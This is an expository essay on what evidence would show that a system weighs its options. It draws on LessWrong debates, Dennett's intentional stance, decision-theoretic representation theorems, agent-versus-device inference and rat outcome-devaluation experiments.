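# Physical Evidence That a System Represents and Evaluates Its Options

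## The question: does the system weigh options, or do we only describe it so?

People often explain what a system did by saying that it weighed its options, meaning that it had several possible actions, judged how good each would be, and took the best. They say this of one another, of some animals and of chess programs. For an ordinary chess program the explanation looks literally true, since a programmer can halt the calculation halfway and find candidate moves in memory with numbers attached. But people could also describe things that nobody believes are choosing in this way. They could say that a pebble rolling down a hillside picks, out of all the paths it might follow, the one that best satisfies the laws of physics, and this description would always give the correct path.

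So a description that predicts a system perfectly may still not show whether the system weighs anything. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what we would have to observe inside a chess program, a neural network or a brain to show that it weighs options.

An *option* is an action the system could take, and an *unchosen option* is one it did not take. *Evaluation* is a process that gives options scores or ranks on which the choice then depends. A *representation* is an internal physical state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it (how much "uses" has to mean is part of the dispute). *Ascription* is describing a system as having options, beliefs or values because the description predicts its behavior, whatever is inside. The pebble's "choice" is only ascription, while the chess program's choice seems to be something more, though it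 is hard to say what.

### Salamon's definition

In 2009 Anna Salamon, writing on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, tried to define the kind of system that actually weighs options. She asked why someone designing an artificial agent would give it an explicit model of what it "could" do, when rivers, thermostats and biological evolution all change the world in specific ways without one.

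She called this kind of procedure a could/would/should algorithm, or CSA. A designer supplies a list of alternatives, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which the algorithm simply labels as actions it "could" take. The designer also supplies an expected payoff U(aᵢ) for each alternative aᵢ, which the algorithm labels as what "would" happen if it took that action. In the "should" step, the algorithm searches the payoffs for the highest U(aᵢ) and triggers the corresponding action.

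Salamon noted that one can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions with any made-up payoffs, because the definition doesn't require either to be sensible. A program that lists "wave" and "turn into a swan", gives them payoffs of 2 and 1 from a random number generator, and then waves is a CSA. She presumed that the CSAs we meet in practice, such as a person thinking about a chess move, use payoffs with some useful property, but she left open what the property was. Finding options and scores inside a system therefore doesn't show that it chooses well, and a system might succeed without having either.

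The word "triggers" matters because the search through the list and the payoffs has to cause the action, and it is not enough for the list and the payoffs to exist somewhere.

### The pebble objection

SilasBarta, a commenter on Salamon's post, doubted that the definition drew any distinction, partly because of how people act. Barta argued that many human actions happen too fast for the brain to form several distinct candidate responses, score them and compare the scores. Even when people believe they are comparing options, Barta said, they often choose by gut feeling and adjust their reasoning afterwards to fit.

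The more general complaint was a dilemma about what it means for the alternatives to be "in" the system. If a system counts as a CSA only when we are physically able to extract the alternatives it considered, then humans do not count, because nobody had the technology to do that. If extraction only has to be possible in principle, Barta argued, then everything counts, even a pebble. An observer who studied a pebble closely enough could learn the laws of physics and use them to compute what would happen in any situation, including situations that never arise. The observer could then list things the pebble "could" do and assign a utility of zero to all of them except the one that obeys the laws. The pebble would then do the thing with the highest utility. If that is enough to make the pebble a CSA, every object is one, and the term is useless.

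*All of conchis's Comments + Replies* records the exchange that followed between Barta and a commenter called conchis. At first conchis accepted the second option in the dilemma and denied that it was a problem. If the alternatives and their utilities can in principle be physically extracted, conchis argued, that grounds the distinction, even though we might not always know which side of it a given system falls on. Barta answered that the word "physically" added nothing, because someone who knows the laws of physics can get data functionally equivalent to alternatives and utilities out of anything. For instance, we know from chemistry that a substance would drop to a lower energy state if a catalyst were present, so we say that it "has a tendency" to go there. The lower state looks like an alternative, with its energy as the utility.

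In response, conchis changed the criterion from whether one could *extract* the alternatives to whether one could observe *physical representations* of them. There would be a case for calling the pebble a CSA if some process inside it represented the paths open to it and the utility of each, but we have no evidence of any such process. The representations may well exist in our own heads once we decide to model the pebble that way, but that doesn't show that the pebble contains them. We do seem to have the evidence for chess-playing computers, and conchis thought that neuroscience was gathering it for the human brain, but warned that people often overstate what brain imaging has found.

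This is a real improvement. In Barta's construction, the list, the zeros and the comparison are all in the observer's notebook, and the pebble would have rolled the same way without the observer. The pebble therefore doesn't meet Salamon's definition, because no search through payoffs "triggers" its motion. One could require that the states standing for the options be in the system and that they affect what it does. Only the first requirement is explicit in conchis's wording, and much of the later trouble comes from experiments that establish the first without the second.

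Barta accepted the new criterion on the condition that someone specify which observations of a system would count as evidence that it had considered several alternatives. The alternatives are easy to identify in chess, but may not be in other systems. Without a rule for interpreting physical states, even the pebble could again be said to consider alternatives because, as philosophers have long argued, an observer with enough freedom of interpretation can find almost any computation in almost any object.

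Barta also asked what a good chess program would be doing if it were not a CSA. One candidate is a program that computes its move from the current position alone, by rules such as "with the bishop here and more than three pawns there, move the knight", without listing or scoring the alternatives. Barta pointed out that for such a program to play well, some other process must already have explored the game, found its regularities and compressed them into the rules. Barta suspected that humans are mostly like this, with evolution having done the exploring. Does such a program count as weighing options, or is it exactly what Salamon meant to exclude?

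Under her definition, the rule-follower fairly clearly does not weigh options, because the definition concerns how the algorithm arrives at the present action. Earlier evaluation, by a designer or during training, explains why the rules are good, but it doesn't mean that the machine lists alternatives now. Still, the rule-follower and the searcher are hard to tell apart from outside, since they might play identical moves. The case is no longer hypothetical, because researchers have trained networks to play strong chess without any search procedure and have looked inside them to see what they compute.

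### Why determinism does not settle the matter

Given its code and the position on the board, a deterministic chess program will produce one particular move. Physics might therefore seem to settle whether the program weighs options before any experiment begins. If the other moves were never going to happen, it is unclear in what sense they were options or what the numbers attached to them describe. Salamon listed this among the puzzles her definition raised. When an agent is bound to take a₁, working out what would follow from a₂ means working out the consequences of something impossible, and a badly built model of the world could predict that the laws of physics would have broken.

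*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had already argued that "could" has a different sense here, which comes from the brain's planning algorithm. The algorithm keeps track of the states it knows how to get to and labels them "reachable". It gives this label to actions automatically, and to other states because they are consequences of actions. From the inside, the label feels like being able to do the thing, and it can attach to an action even when it is physically certain that the person will never perform it. In the comments, Yudkowsky concluded that choosing does not require that it was physically possible to choose differently, just as a calculator can add even though it is deterministic.

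A commenter replied that this was a matter of definitions, not fact. That seems fair for the word "choice", which anyone can reserve for undetermined acts. But whether a brain contains anything like the label, and whether the label affects what the person does, are questions of fact.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had reached a similar position from the engineering side. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes a person as choosing among alternative actions and taking the one whose consequences look best. The mechanism that makes the choice is deterministic, but it generates the choices by computing with a nondeterministic theory, which can include actions the person will never take.

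The LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent, both written as Python functions. The function agent() returns an integer that encodes an action, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. We can extend the post's example by giving agent() a table of payoffs (5 for action 1, 3 for action 2 and 4 for action 3) and an instruction to return the action with the highest payoff. It then always returns 1. But if a programmer changes the payoff for action 2 from 3 to 6, it returns 2. The original payoff for action 2 was therefore part of the reason agent() returned 1, even though action 2 never occurred.

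A version of agent() whose entire code is "return 1" is just as deterministic and gives the same output, but it contains no entry for action 2 that anyone could change. The question is about this difference, which does not depend on determinism.

In real systems, as in these toy programs, a system may be able to take an action without representing it as an option. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, remarked under Yudkowsky's post that our internal algorithms may never enumerate many of the things we could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Evidence that a system can take an action therefore doesn't show that the system considered it.

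A system may also represent its options without those representations affecting what it chooses. In the same discussion, Nick Tarleton raised the possibility that conscious deliberation only rationalises conclusions already reached by other means, though he thought this unpromising. Michael Vassar distinguished explicit verbal reasoning, much of which people make up after the fact, from the neural processing that determines what they do. If Vassar is right, a person's sincere report of having weighed two jobs against each other is weak evidence of how they decided, and one has to look at the processing itself.

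### Recording, decoding and intervention

The most basic method is *recording*, which means measuring a system's internal activity while it works. With a conventional program, the experimenter can print the contents of memory at each step. With an artificial neural network, which computes by passing numbers through layers of simple units, the experimenter saves those numbers. Brains are much harder to record. Fine electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of individual neurons, but only a tiny fraction of them, while scanners cover the whole brain but blur together the activity of many cells. For example, when a rat is at a fork in a maze with food at the end of both arms, one of its neurons might fire ten times a second if the right arm holds one pellet and twenty times a second if it holds two. This suggests that the neuron represents the value of the right arm, but it may just be responding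 to the smell of the food.

*Decoding* tries to predict a variable from the recorded activity. The experimenter collects many trials, trains a statistical predictor on some of them and tests it on the rest. Neuroscientists call the trained predictor a decoder, and people who study artificial networks usually call it a probe. Suppose a decoder uses the activity of fifty of the rat's neurons at the fork to predict how much food is in the right arm, and it succeeds even on trials where the rat goes left. Then the brain holds information about an option the rat did not take, but this does not show that the brain uses that information. The decoder may also have computed the answer itself. Given only the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, a powerful enough decoder could find the best move by running its own chess calculation, even though the pieces do not evaluate moves. This is the pebble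 objection again, and it is one reason researchers often prefer very simple decoders, such as a weighted sum of the recorded activity.

*Intervention* means changing an internal state directly and observing the effect on behaviour. Rewriting the entry for action 2 in the table was an intervention. In the rat, it might mean stimulating the neurons that seem to carry the value of the right arm and checking whether the animal turns right more often. A common form in artificial networks is *activation patching*, which replaces part of the network's activity with the activity it had on another input. Suppose a network reads the prizes behind two doors and chooses one. It chooses door A when the prizes are 5 behind A and 3 behind B, but switches to B when B's prize is raised to 8. The experimenter runs the network on the first input again, but replaces the activity of the few units suspected of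 holding B's prize with their activity from the second run. If the network now picks B, its choice depends on something those units carry.

The copied activity might still be a plain command to go to B. To test this, the experimenter puts 9 behind door A and patches again. If the activity encodes a score of 8 for B, the network should now choose A, whereas a command would still send it to B. Even if the network chooses A, the units might hold only the strength of a tendency to go to B, with no estimate of the prize. How far an experiment must rule this out depends on what one thinks weighing options consists in.

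There are four main views on this question. One is that a system has options and values whenever describing it that way predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no further fact inside the system for an experiment to find. A more demanding view is that a system weighs its options if it adjusts its actions appropriately when someone changes its situation or the consequences of its actions, whatever its internal machinery. Others side with conchis and require internal states that represent the options and their values and help produce the choice. Some researchers argue that a system can choose well without representing options or values, because learning or evolution can give it a policy, a rule that leads straight from situations to actions.

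## The view that a useful ascription is all there is

The least demanding of the four views holds that a successful ascription is enough, so it requires no evidence from inside the system. Philosophers arrived at it by thinking about beliefs, and economists by thinking about what people buy.

### Treating a system as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Or we can treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act on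 those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*.

Dennett held that any system for which this method yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. The method is powerful. A chess position usually allows dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An observer who assumes that a chess computer wants to win and understands the position can expect it to play one of these, without knowing anything about its code.

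This seems to make belief depend on who is looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do, particle by particle. They would have no more need to treat us as believers than an engineer has to treat a thermostat as one, so from their point of view we might seem to have no beliefs. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still not notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

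Dennett thought the inside of a system was relevant. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there isn't much reason to say that its states are about heat. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its insides have to become far more complicated, and it becomes hard to imagine any other job it could do. At that point we have good reason to interpret some of its internal states as representations of the room. But for Dennett, they are representations because of their role in regulating behaviour that the stance already predicts. The commenter conchis wanted to find representations first and then conclude that the system chooses, whereas Dennett starts with a system whose behaviour the stance predicts and then interprets some of its internal states as representations.

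Dennett also distinguished two claims that people often confuse: that human behaviour has the pattern we describe with talk of beliefs and desires, and that a matching pattern inside the brain produces this behaviour. He considered the first beyond doubt. He expected some loose version of the second to prove correct, but said the reasons for believing it were not overwhelming. On his view, people would still have beliefs if the second claim were false.

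### The program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early

Dennett's favourite illustration, which Cummins (1986) quotes at length in *Inexplicit Information*, came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program. The designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program, at any level, amounted to a stored statement to that effect. The habit emerged from computations about other things.

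Cummins asked how this could happen, and found several quite different mechanisms:

- The program might consider its pieces in order, from the least valuable to the most valuable, and move on whenever it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring rule rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, because it is hard to be aggressive so early. The program will then reach the queen much sooner than its designer intended.
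- It might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them in similar ways, until bringing out the queen is the only way to protect the knights. In this case the early queen is really the opponents' goal.
- It might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", and simply execute it. Cummins argued that this program doesn't believe the rule any more than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when someone pulls it. The program can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or revise it in the light of evidence.

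Cummins also mentioned a program that, while running, derives the goal of deploying its queen from a general rule about using its highest-rated piece. He set this case aside as boring because the program does represent the goal, even though its programmer never wrote it down.

The designer's remark would predict all of these programs about equally well in ordinary games. This supports Dennett's claim that the ascription is useful and doesn't depend on a stored sentence. But the programs would play differently against an unusual opponent. If the opponent leaves the knights alone, the program with the weak central tactics may keep its queen at home, while the one that executes the instruction will bring it out anyway.

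The example also shows that a system can weigh options without having a preference we ascribe to it. The program that goes through its pieces in order scores individual moves, including queen moves, and its choice depends on those scores, but "get the queen out early" is not one of the options it scores.

### When is a pattern real?

If usefulness is the test, we need a way to say how useful a description has to be. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrowed one from information theory. He printed several frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Every row was supposed to alternate ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black bars. But Dennett added random errors, more to some frames than to others.

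Listing the colour of every dot transmits a frame exactly and takes 900 bits. If the frame has few errors, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer. With nine wrong dots, each exception takes about ten bits, so the whole message needs fewer than 150. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming them one by one would take more than 900 bits, but an efficient code needs only about 730, which is still slightly shorter than the full list. If half of them are wrong, describing the bars doesn't shorten the message at all. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

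Dennett connected this to choice using the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and one could use the moving shapes it produces to build a computer of around ten trillion cells that runs a chess program. Someone who knows the rule could predict the grid perfectly by updating every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. If they guessed that the grid was playing chess, they could instead work out white's best move in their head and use it to predict the next few hundred thousand steps, with some risk of error. Describing the grid's behaviour in terms of moves and goals therefore compresses it enormously, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion.

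This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ascriptions are just stories. It is less clear which data contain the pattern. Compression always applies to a particular set of data, and in most of Dennett's examples the data are the system's behavior.

### Utility as a summary of choices

Economists have a more precise version of the same idea. Suppose we offer a shopper two fruits at a time. The shopper takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and an apple over a cherry. These choices fix a ranking, which we can summarise with a *utility function* that gives each fruit a number so that the shopper always takes the fruit with the higher number. We could use 3, 2 and 1 for the apple, banana and cherry, but 100, 2 and 1 would fit equally well, and so would 0, −5 and −900.

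The summary does rule out some patterns of choice. If the shopper had taken the cherry over the apple, no numbers would work, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. But three goods make a weak test. Six of the eight possible sets of answers to the three questions fit some ranking, so a shopper who tossed a coin each time would look like a utility maximiser three times out of four. With ten goods, coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million tries.

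We can learn more about the numbers from choices between gambles. If the shopper is indifferent between a banana and an even chance of an apple or a cherry, and maximises expected utility, the banana's number has to be halfway between the other two. That excludes 100, 2 and 1, but allows both 3, 2 and 1 and 50, 30 and 10. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that infinitely many functions still fit, because we can move the zero and change the size of the unit, as we do when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

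The statistician Leonard Savage extended this approach to people who don't know the odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considered preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, such as carrying an umbrella when it may or may not rain. His axioms require, among other things, that the person can rank all the acts consistently, and that their preference between two acts depends only on the states in which the outcomes differ. Savage proved that if someone's preferences obey all the axioms, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility. The preferences then determine a unique set of probabilities, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

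Results like this are called *representation theorems*, but "representation" here means a mathematical description of the preferences, not a state inside the person. Savage's theorem doesn't prove that anybody obeys the axioms, and experiments have found many people who don't. It also doesn't prove that someone who obeys them has these probabilities and utilities in their head, or ever multiplies one by the other.

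Even the uniqueness is weaker than it looks, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.3, and prefers a sure payoff of 4 units of utility to a bet that pays 10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. This preference fits expected utility theory, since the bet is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3. We can replace every probability p with 9p + 1, so that rain gets 3.7 and dry weather gets 7.3. These numbers add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. To score an option, we multiply its payoff in each state by that state's new number, subtract the payoff, and add the results. The sure payoff still scores higher, with (4 × 3.7 − 4) + (4 × 7.3 − 4) = 36, while the bet scores 10 × 3.7 − 10 = 27.

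The new scores are always nine times the expected utility, so they lead to the same choices. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we have already decided to describe the person as maximising expected utility. We can't tell from the choices whether the person has degrees of belief that behave like probabilities or has Zynda's odd ones and combines them by an odd rule.

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg concluded more broadly that we can't learn from these theorems what degrees of belief and utilities are. Real people violate the axioms, and even if they didn't, we would need some further reason to identify the numbers in the theorem with anything in their psychology. Defining "belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns would not guarantee that belief in this sense explains why people act as they do.

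### "As if" models and mindless economics

Many economists would reply that they never meant to describe anyone's psychology. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them at a glance. Nobody thinks he actually solves them, but assuming that he does predicts his shots well, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow reach about the same results. Friedman also suggested that we can predict where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can, given the position of its neighbours. He thought we should judge such models by their predictions, not by whether their assumptions are realistic.

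This is a reasonable defence of using the models, but it doesn't support the view that useful ascription is all there is. Friedman's examples work because we know there is a further fact about the billiard player and the leaves, and that the model gets it wrong. A botanist could find out why the leaves actually grow as they do.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer came closer to denying that there is anything more to find, at least within economics. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argued that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. If brain scans inspire a theory that predicts new choices, we can test it by observing choices, and the scans have no further role. A theory that predicts no new choices adds nothing, because, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), "the testable implications of a theory are its content". They also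 held that only a person's choices, and not a physiological examination, can reveal how averse to risk that person is.

This is a reasonable rule for dividing labour. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect cigarette sales may not care how smokers' brains arrive at their decisions. But the argument depends on the assumption that choices are the only thing worth predicting. A theory that the brain scores each option and a theory that it follows habits predict different findings in the brain, even if they predict the same purchases.

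Dietrich and List accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists use old pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Sciences also tend to gain new kinds of evidence, as physics did with better instruments, so there is no good reason to restrict economics to evidence from choices forever. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, because it has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

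An example that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen shows why this matters for prediction. A dinner guest who would normally take the largest apple is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When only the medium and the small apple are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness ("never take the biggest"), may want the other guests' approval, or may have complicated preferences about apples in company. These explanations all fit the guest's choices, but they predict different things about what the guest would say if asked, and perhaps about what the guest would do with nobody watching.

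Dietrich and List conclude that we should take preferences and beliefs to be as real as electrons, because our best theories of choice refer to them and scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist. They note that Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science, also favours this *mentalist* reading when decision theory is used to explain behaviour, but prefers a behaviourist reading when it is used to advise people.

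Dietrich and List's argument for mentalism, however, leaves open whether a search inside the brain would find what conchis was asking for. They distinguish the mind from the brain, and they reject the idea that economists should replace talk of preferences with talk of neurons. They take motivating action to be characteristic of a preference, and someone could have preferences in this sense without a separate brain state for each option.

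### Agents and devices

Dennett never said exactly how much better the intentional stance has to predict than its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They take a system that receives inputs x and produces actions y, and describe it in two ways. A *device* description says directly which action follows which input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it. If an observer thinks at the outset that the two kinds of description are equally likely to be right, Bayes' rule gives

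P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

Here M_g(y | x) is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the actions the system actually took, and M_d(y | x) is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. In each agent description, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Each device description is a table that gives the next move based on the triangle's last move and whatever is in the square ahead.

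A small example of our own shows how the numbers arise. Suppose the triangle has been moving right along a passage. It moves right twice more, then turns and moves up three times along a side passage that leads to the magenta balloon. Each of these five moves is the single best step towards that balloon, and the square ahead is always empty.

Under the agent descriptions, magenta has a 1/4 chance of being the goal. The observer starts with no idea how often the triangle makes mistakes, so the first correct move gets a probability of 1/2. The next four get 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, as the observer becomes more confident in the triangle's accuracy. Multiplying these five probabilities gives 1/6, so the agent descriptions give the whole path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24.

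The device description starts with all four directions equally likely in each situation and updates the probabilities after each move. When the last move was "right" and the square ahead is empty, the first move right gets a probability of 1/4 and the next gets 2/5. The triangle then moves up in the same situation, and that move gets only 1/6. The last move is now "up", which is a new situation, so the final two moves get 1/4 and 2/5. The product of the five probabilities is 1/600. The agent description gave these moves a probability at least 25 times higher, so the formula gives a probability of at least 25/26, or about 96%, that the triangle is an agent.

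The device loses mainly because the balloon's position explains why the triangle turned where it did and not one square earlier, and nothing in the square ahead explains this.

In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and the agent description made its path about 940 times more probable than the device description did. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, their method still classified it as an agent. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device.

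These verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions the observer included. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It came out as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise the device description predicted its path far better. A triangle that followed the walls came out as a device, but "stay away from walls" was not on the list of goals, so no agent description could have captured its behavior directly. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although both descriptions were poor. Guessing that all four directions were equally likely at every step would have made the path about twenty times more probable than the device description did.

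Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. This fits Dennett's view less well than it seems to, since he insisted that the success of the stance was objective. The two views are compatible if we choose the set of descriptions, but how well a *given* set predicts is an objective fact.

### Does this exclude the pebble?

This view excludes the pebble as Barta described it. Barta's observer assigns the utilities only after working out the path from physics, so they predict nothing new. Dennett considered a similar case, the lectern in his lecture room. We could describe it as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and made up the belief and the desire to fit.

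Orseau and colleagues say much the same about a falling stone. It is easier to use Newton's laws directly than to say that the stone wants to reach the ground, because we would then still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

A marble dropped into a rough bowl is a harder case. Its exact path is very difficult to calculate, but anyone who supposes that the marble "wants" to reach the bottom can predict where it will end up, so the intentional stance beats detailed physics here. Dennett could answer that one prediction about one sort of event is too small a success to count, and that "things roll downhill until something stops them" works just as well without mentioning wants. This seems right, but it means that the marble is ruled out because a simple alternative happens to be available. The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues for the same reason, since they can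 describe it about equally briefly as a device that starts heating when the room is too cold or as an agent that wants to keep the room at a certain temperature.

Predictive advantage gives roughly the right answer about pebbles, but for a reason that has little to do with weighing options. A pebble fails the test because we have an easier way to predict it, not because nothing inside it lists or compares paths. A system whose physics we found too complicated to predict from could pass the test even if nothing inside it listed or compared paths.

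### Systems that behave alike and differ inside

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, contains a network that can choose a strong move from the current position without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that is entirely reactive and yet strongly invites the intentional stance. A description of the network as a device would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. If a second program chose the same moves by listing and scoring alternatives, their formula would give both programs the same probability of being agents, because it uses only inputs and actions.

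Someone who holds this view can accept that consequence and say that both programs want to win and differ only in their engineering. This is sensible for many purposes, since an opponent faces the same problem against either program. But the earlier question was whether the system gives its options scores on which its choice depends. The two programs differ in that respect, so treating them as the same answers a different question.

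Dennett has a deeper reason for not worrying about such differences. In *Real Patterns* he imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Both predict her well over the years, but they make mistakes on different occasions, which each attributes to noise. Dennett argued that there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. This could be true of the fine detail of what people believe, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether a program keeps a table of scores. Brown and Jones interpret one system differently, whereas here one interpretation fits two systems that a programmer could quickly tell apart.

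Two systems that have behaved alike so far might behave differently in new circumstances. An experimenter can check for this with a *devaluation test*, making a reward worthless and seeing whether the system stops working for it. An observer who cares about prediction has good reason to run such tests, because they can reveal differences that months of passive watching would not.

Dennett's own criterion, that a pattern is real whenever it compresses the data, also gives us a reason to look inside, because the data need not be limited to outward behaviour. We could record every state of each program's memory while it plays, and look for the shortest description of that record. Describing the record in terms of candidate moves and their scores would shorten it a great deal for the program that searches, but might not shorten it at all for the network that reacts. By Dennett's criterion, then,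 weighing options can be a real pattern in one of these machines and absent from the other, even if they always play the same moves.

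## The view that behaviour under changed conditions is enough

A more demanding view than Dennett's also relies on behaviour alone, but it requires testing how the system responds when someone changes the consequences of its actions. A system that weighs its options should drop an action once the result is no longer worth having, whereas a system that only repeats what worked before should keep going, at least for a while. Animal psychologists turned this idea into an experiment, and AI researchers later used it in a definition and a theorem.

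### Making the food unattractive

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants food and expects the lever to deliver it. Or it may have learned to press whenever it sees the lever, because food followed earlier presses. The rat's behaviour during training would look the same in either case. *Outcome devaluation* distinguishes the two cases by making the food unattractive while the lever is out of reach.

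*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an experiment, published by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, in which hungry rats received sugar pellets and grain pellets. Each rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other kind regardless of what it did. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the first 50 pellets required one press each, and the next 50 required an average of nine presses each.

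The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back and counted how often the rats pressed it, without delivering any pellets.

Rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something disgusting, because pressing produced nothing.

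Suppose a rat's habit is a single stored number for pressing, called a *cached value*, which moves a little towards the value of the reward after every press. If a pellet is worth 1 and every press earns a pellet, the number climbs towards 1. The illness occurs with no lever present, so the rat doesn't press and the number doesn't change. When the lever returns, the rat should at first press as eagerly as before. It will slow down as its presses go unrewarded, but so will a rat that still likes the pellets. If the habit is a cached value, then, there should be no difference between the groups.

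To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces this pellet, and that this pellet is now disgusting. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the change by giving the food a reward of 1 during training and −1 after the poisoning. A rat that works out what pressing leads to, and then checks what that is worth now, arrives at −1 and stops pressing.

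The fall in lever pressing is good evidence that the rat evaluates the outcome, but weaker evidence that it compares options, since a rat with one lever might just lose interest in it. The test can't show whether the rat imagines possible futures. Recordings from rats at choice points provide more direct evidence about that.

### When practice turns an action into a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. As Nelson reports, devaluation reduced lever pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. When the lever began to deliver food again, the rats with an aversion to it pressed less in both groups. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the food, but this didn't affect their pressing until the food reappeared.

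A strong point in favour of the test is that it distinguishes between two rats that press the same lever in the same box, and doesn't credit every animal with representing and evaluating its options.

Sensitivity to devaluation also depended on how training was spread over time and on the reward schedule. In another of Adams's experiments, some rats earned only 100 rewards but made about 500 presses. They remained sensitive to devaluation if they had trained over two days, but not if they had trained over ten. On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of earning food, so faster pressing earns more. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so beyond a certain point faster pressing earns almost nothing extra. Dickinson and two colleagues found in 1983 that ratio training left rats sensitive to devaluation and interval training did not,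 even when the chance of reward per press was the same. Perez and Dickinson note that the earliest devaluation experiments on lever pressing, which all failed to find an effect, used interval schedules.

Long practice doesn't always produce habits. Nelson cites experiments by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla in which rats that had learned several actions for different rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation after extended training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just had some, although individual rats varied. Having a choice during training also seems to help prevent habits. Perez and Dickinson describe rats that trained on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain and one for sugar solution. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when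 only one lever was present in the test.

### Belief and desire

Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its intentions only if we have evidence that the action comes from a belief that it causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) explains that devaluing the outcome tests the desire, while the belief criterion is met only if the effect of devaluation depends on the causal link between action and outcome.

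The second criterion is there because a rat might avoid a lever that reminds it of disgusting pellets without knowing that pressing produces them. To rule this out, an experimenter could train a rat to push a single pole left for sugar and right for grain, and then devalue the sugar. The pole should remind the rat of both foods equally, so if the rat pushes left less often but still pushes right, it must know which movement produces which food.

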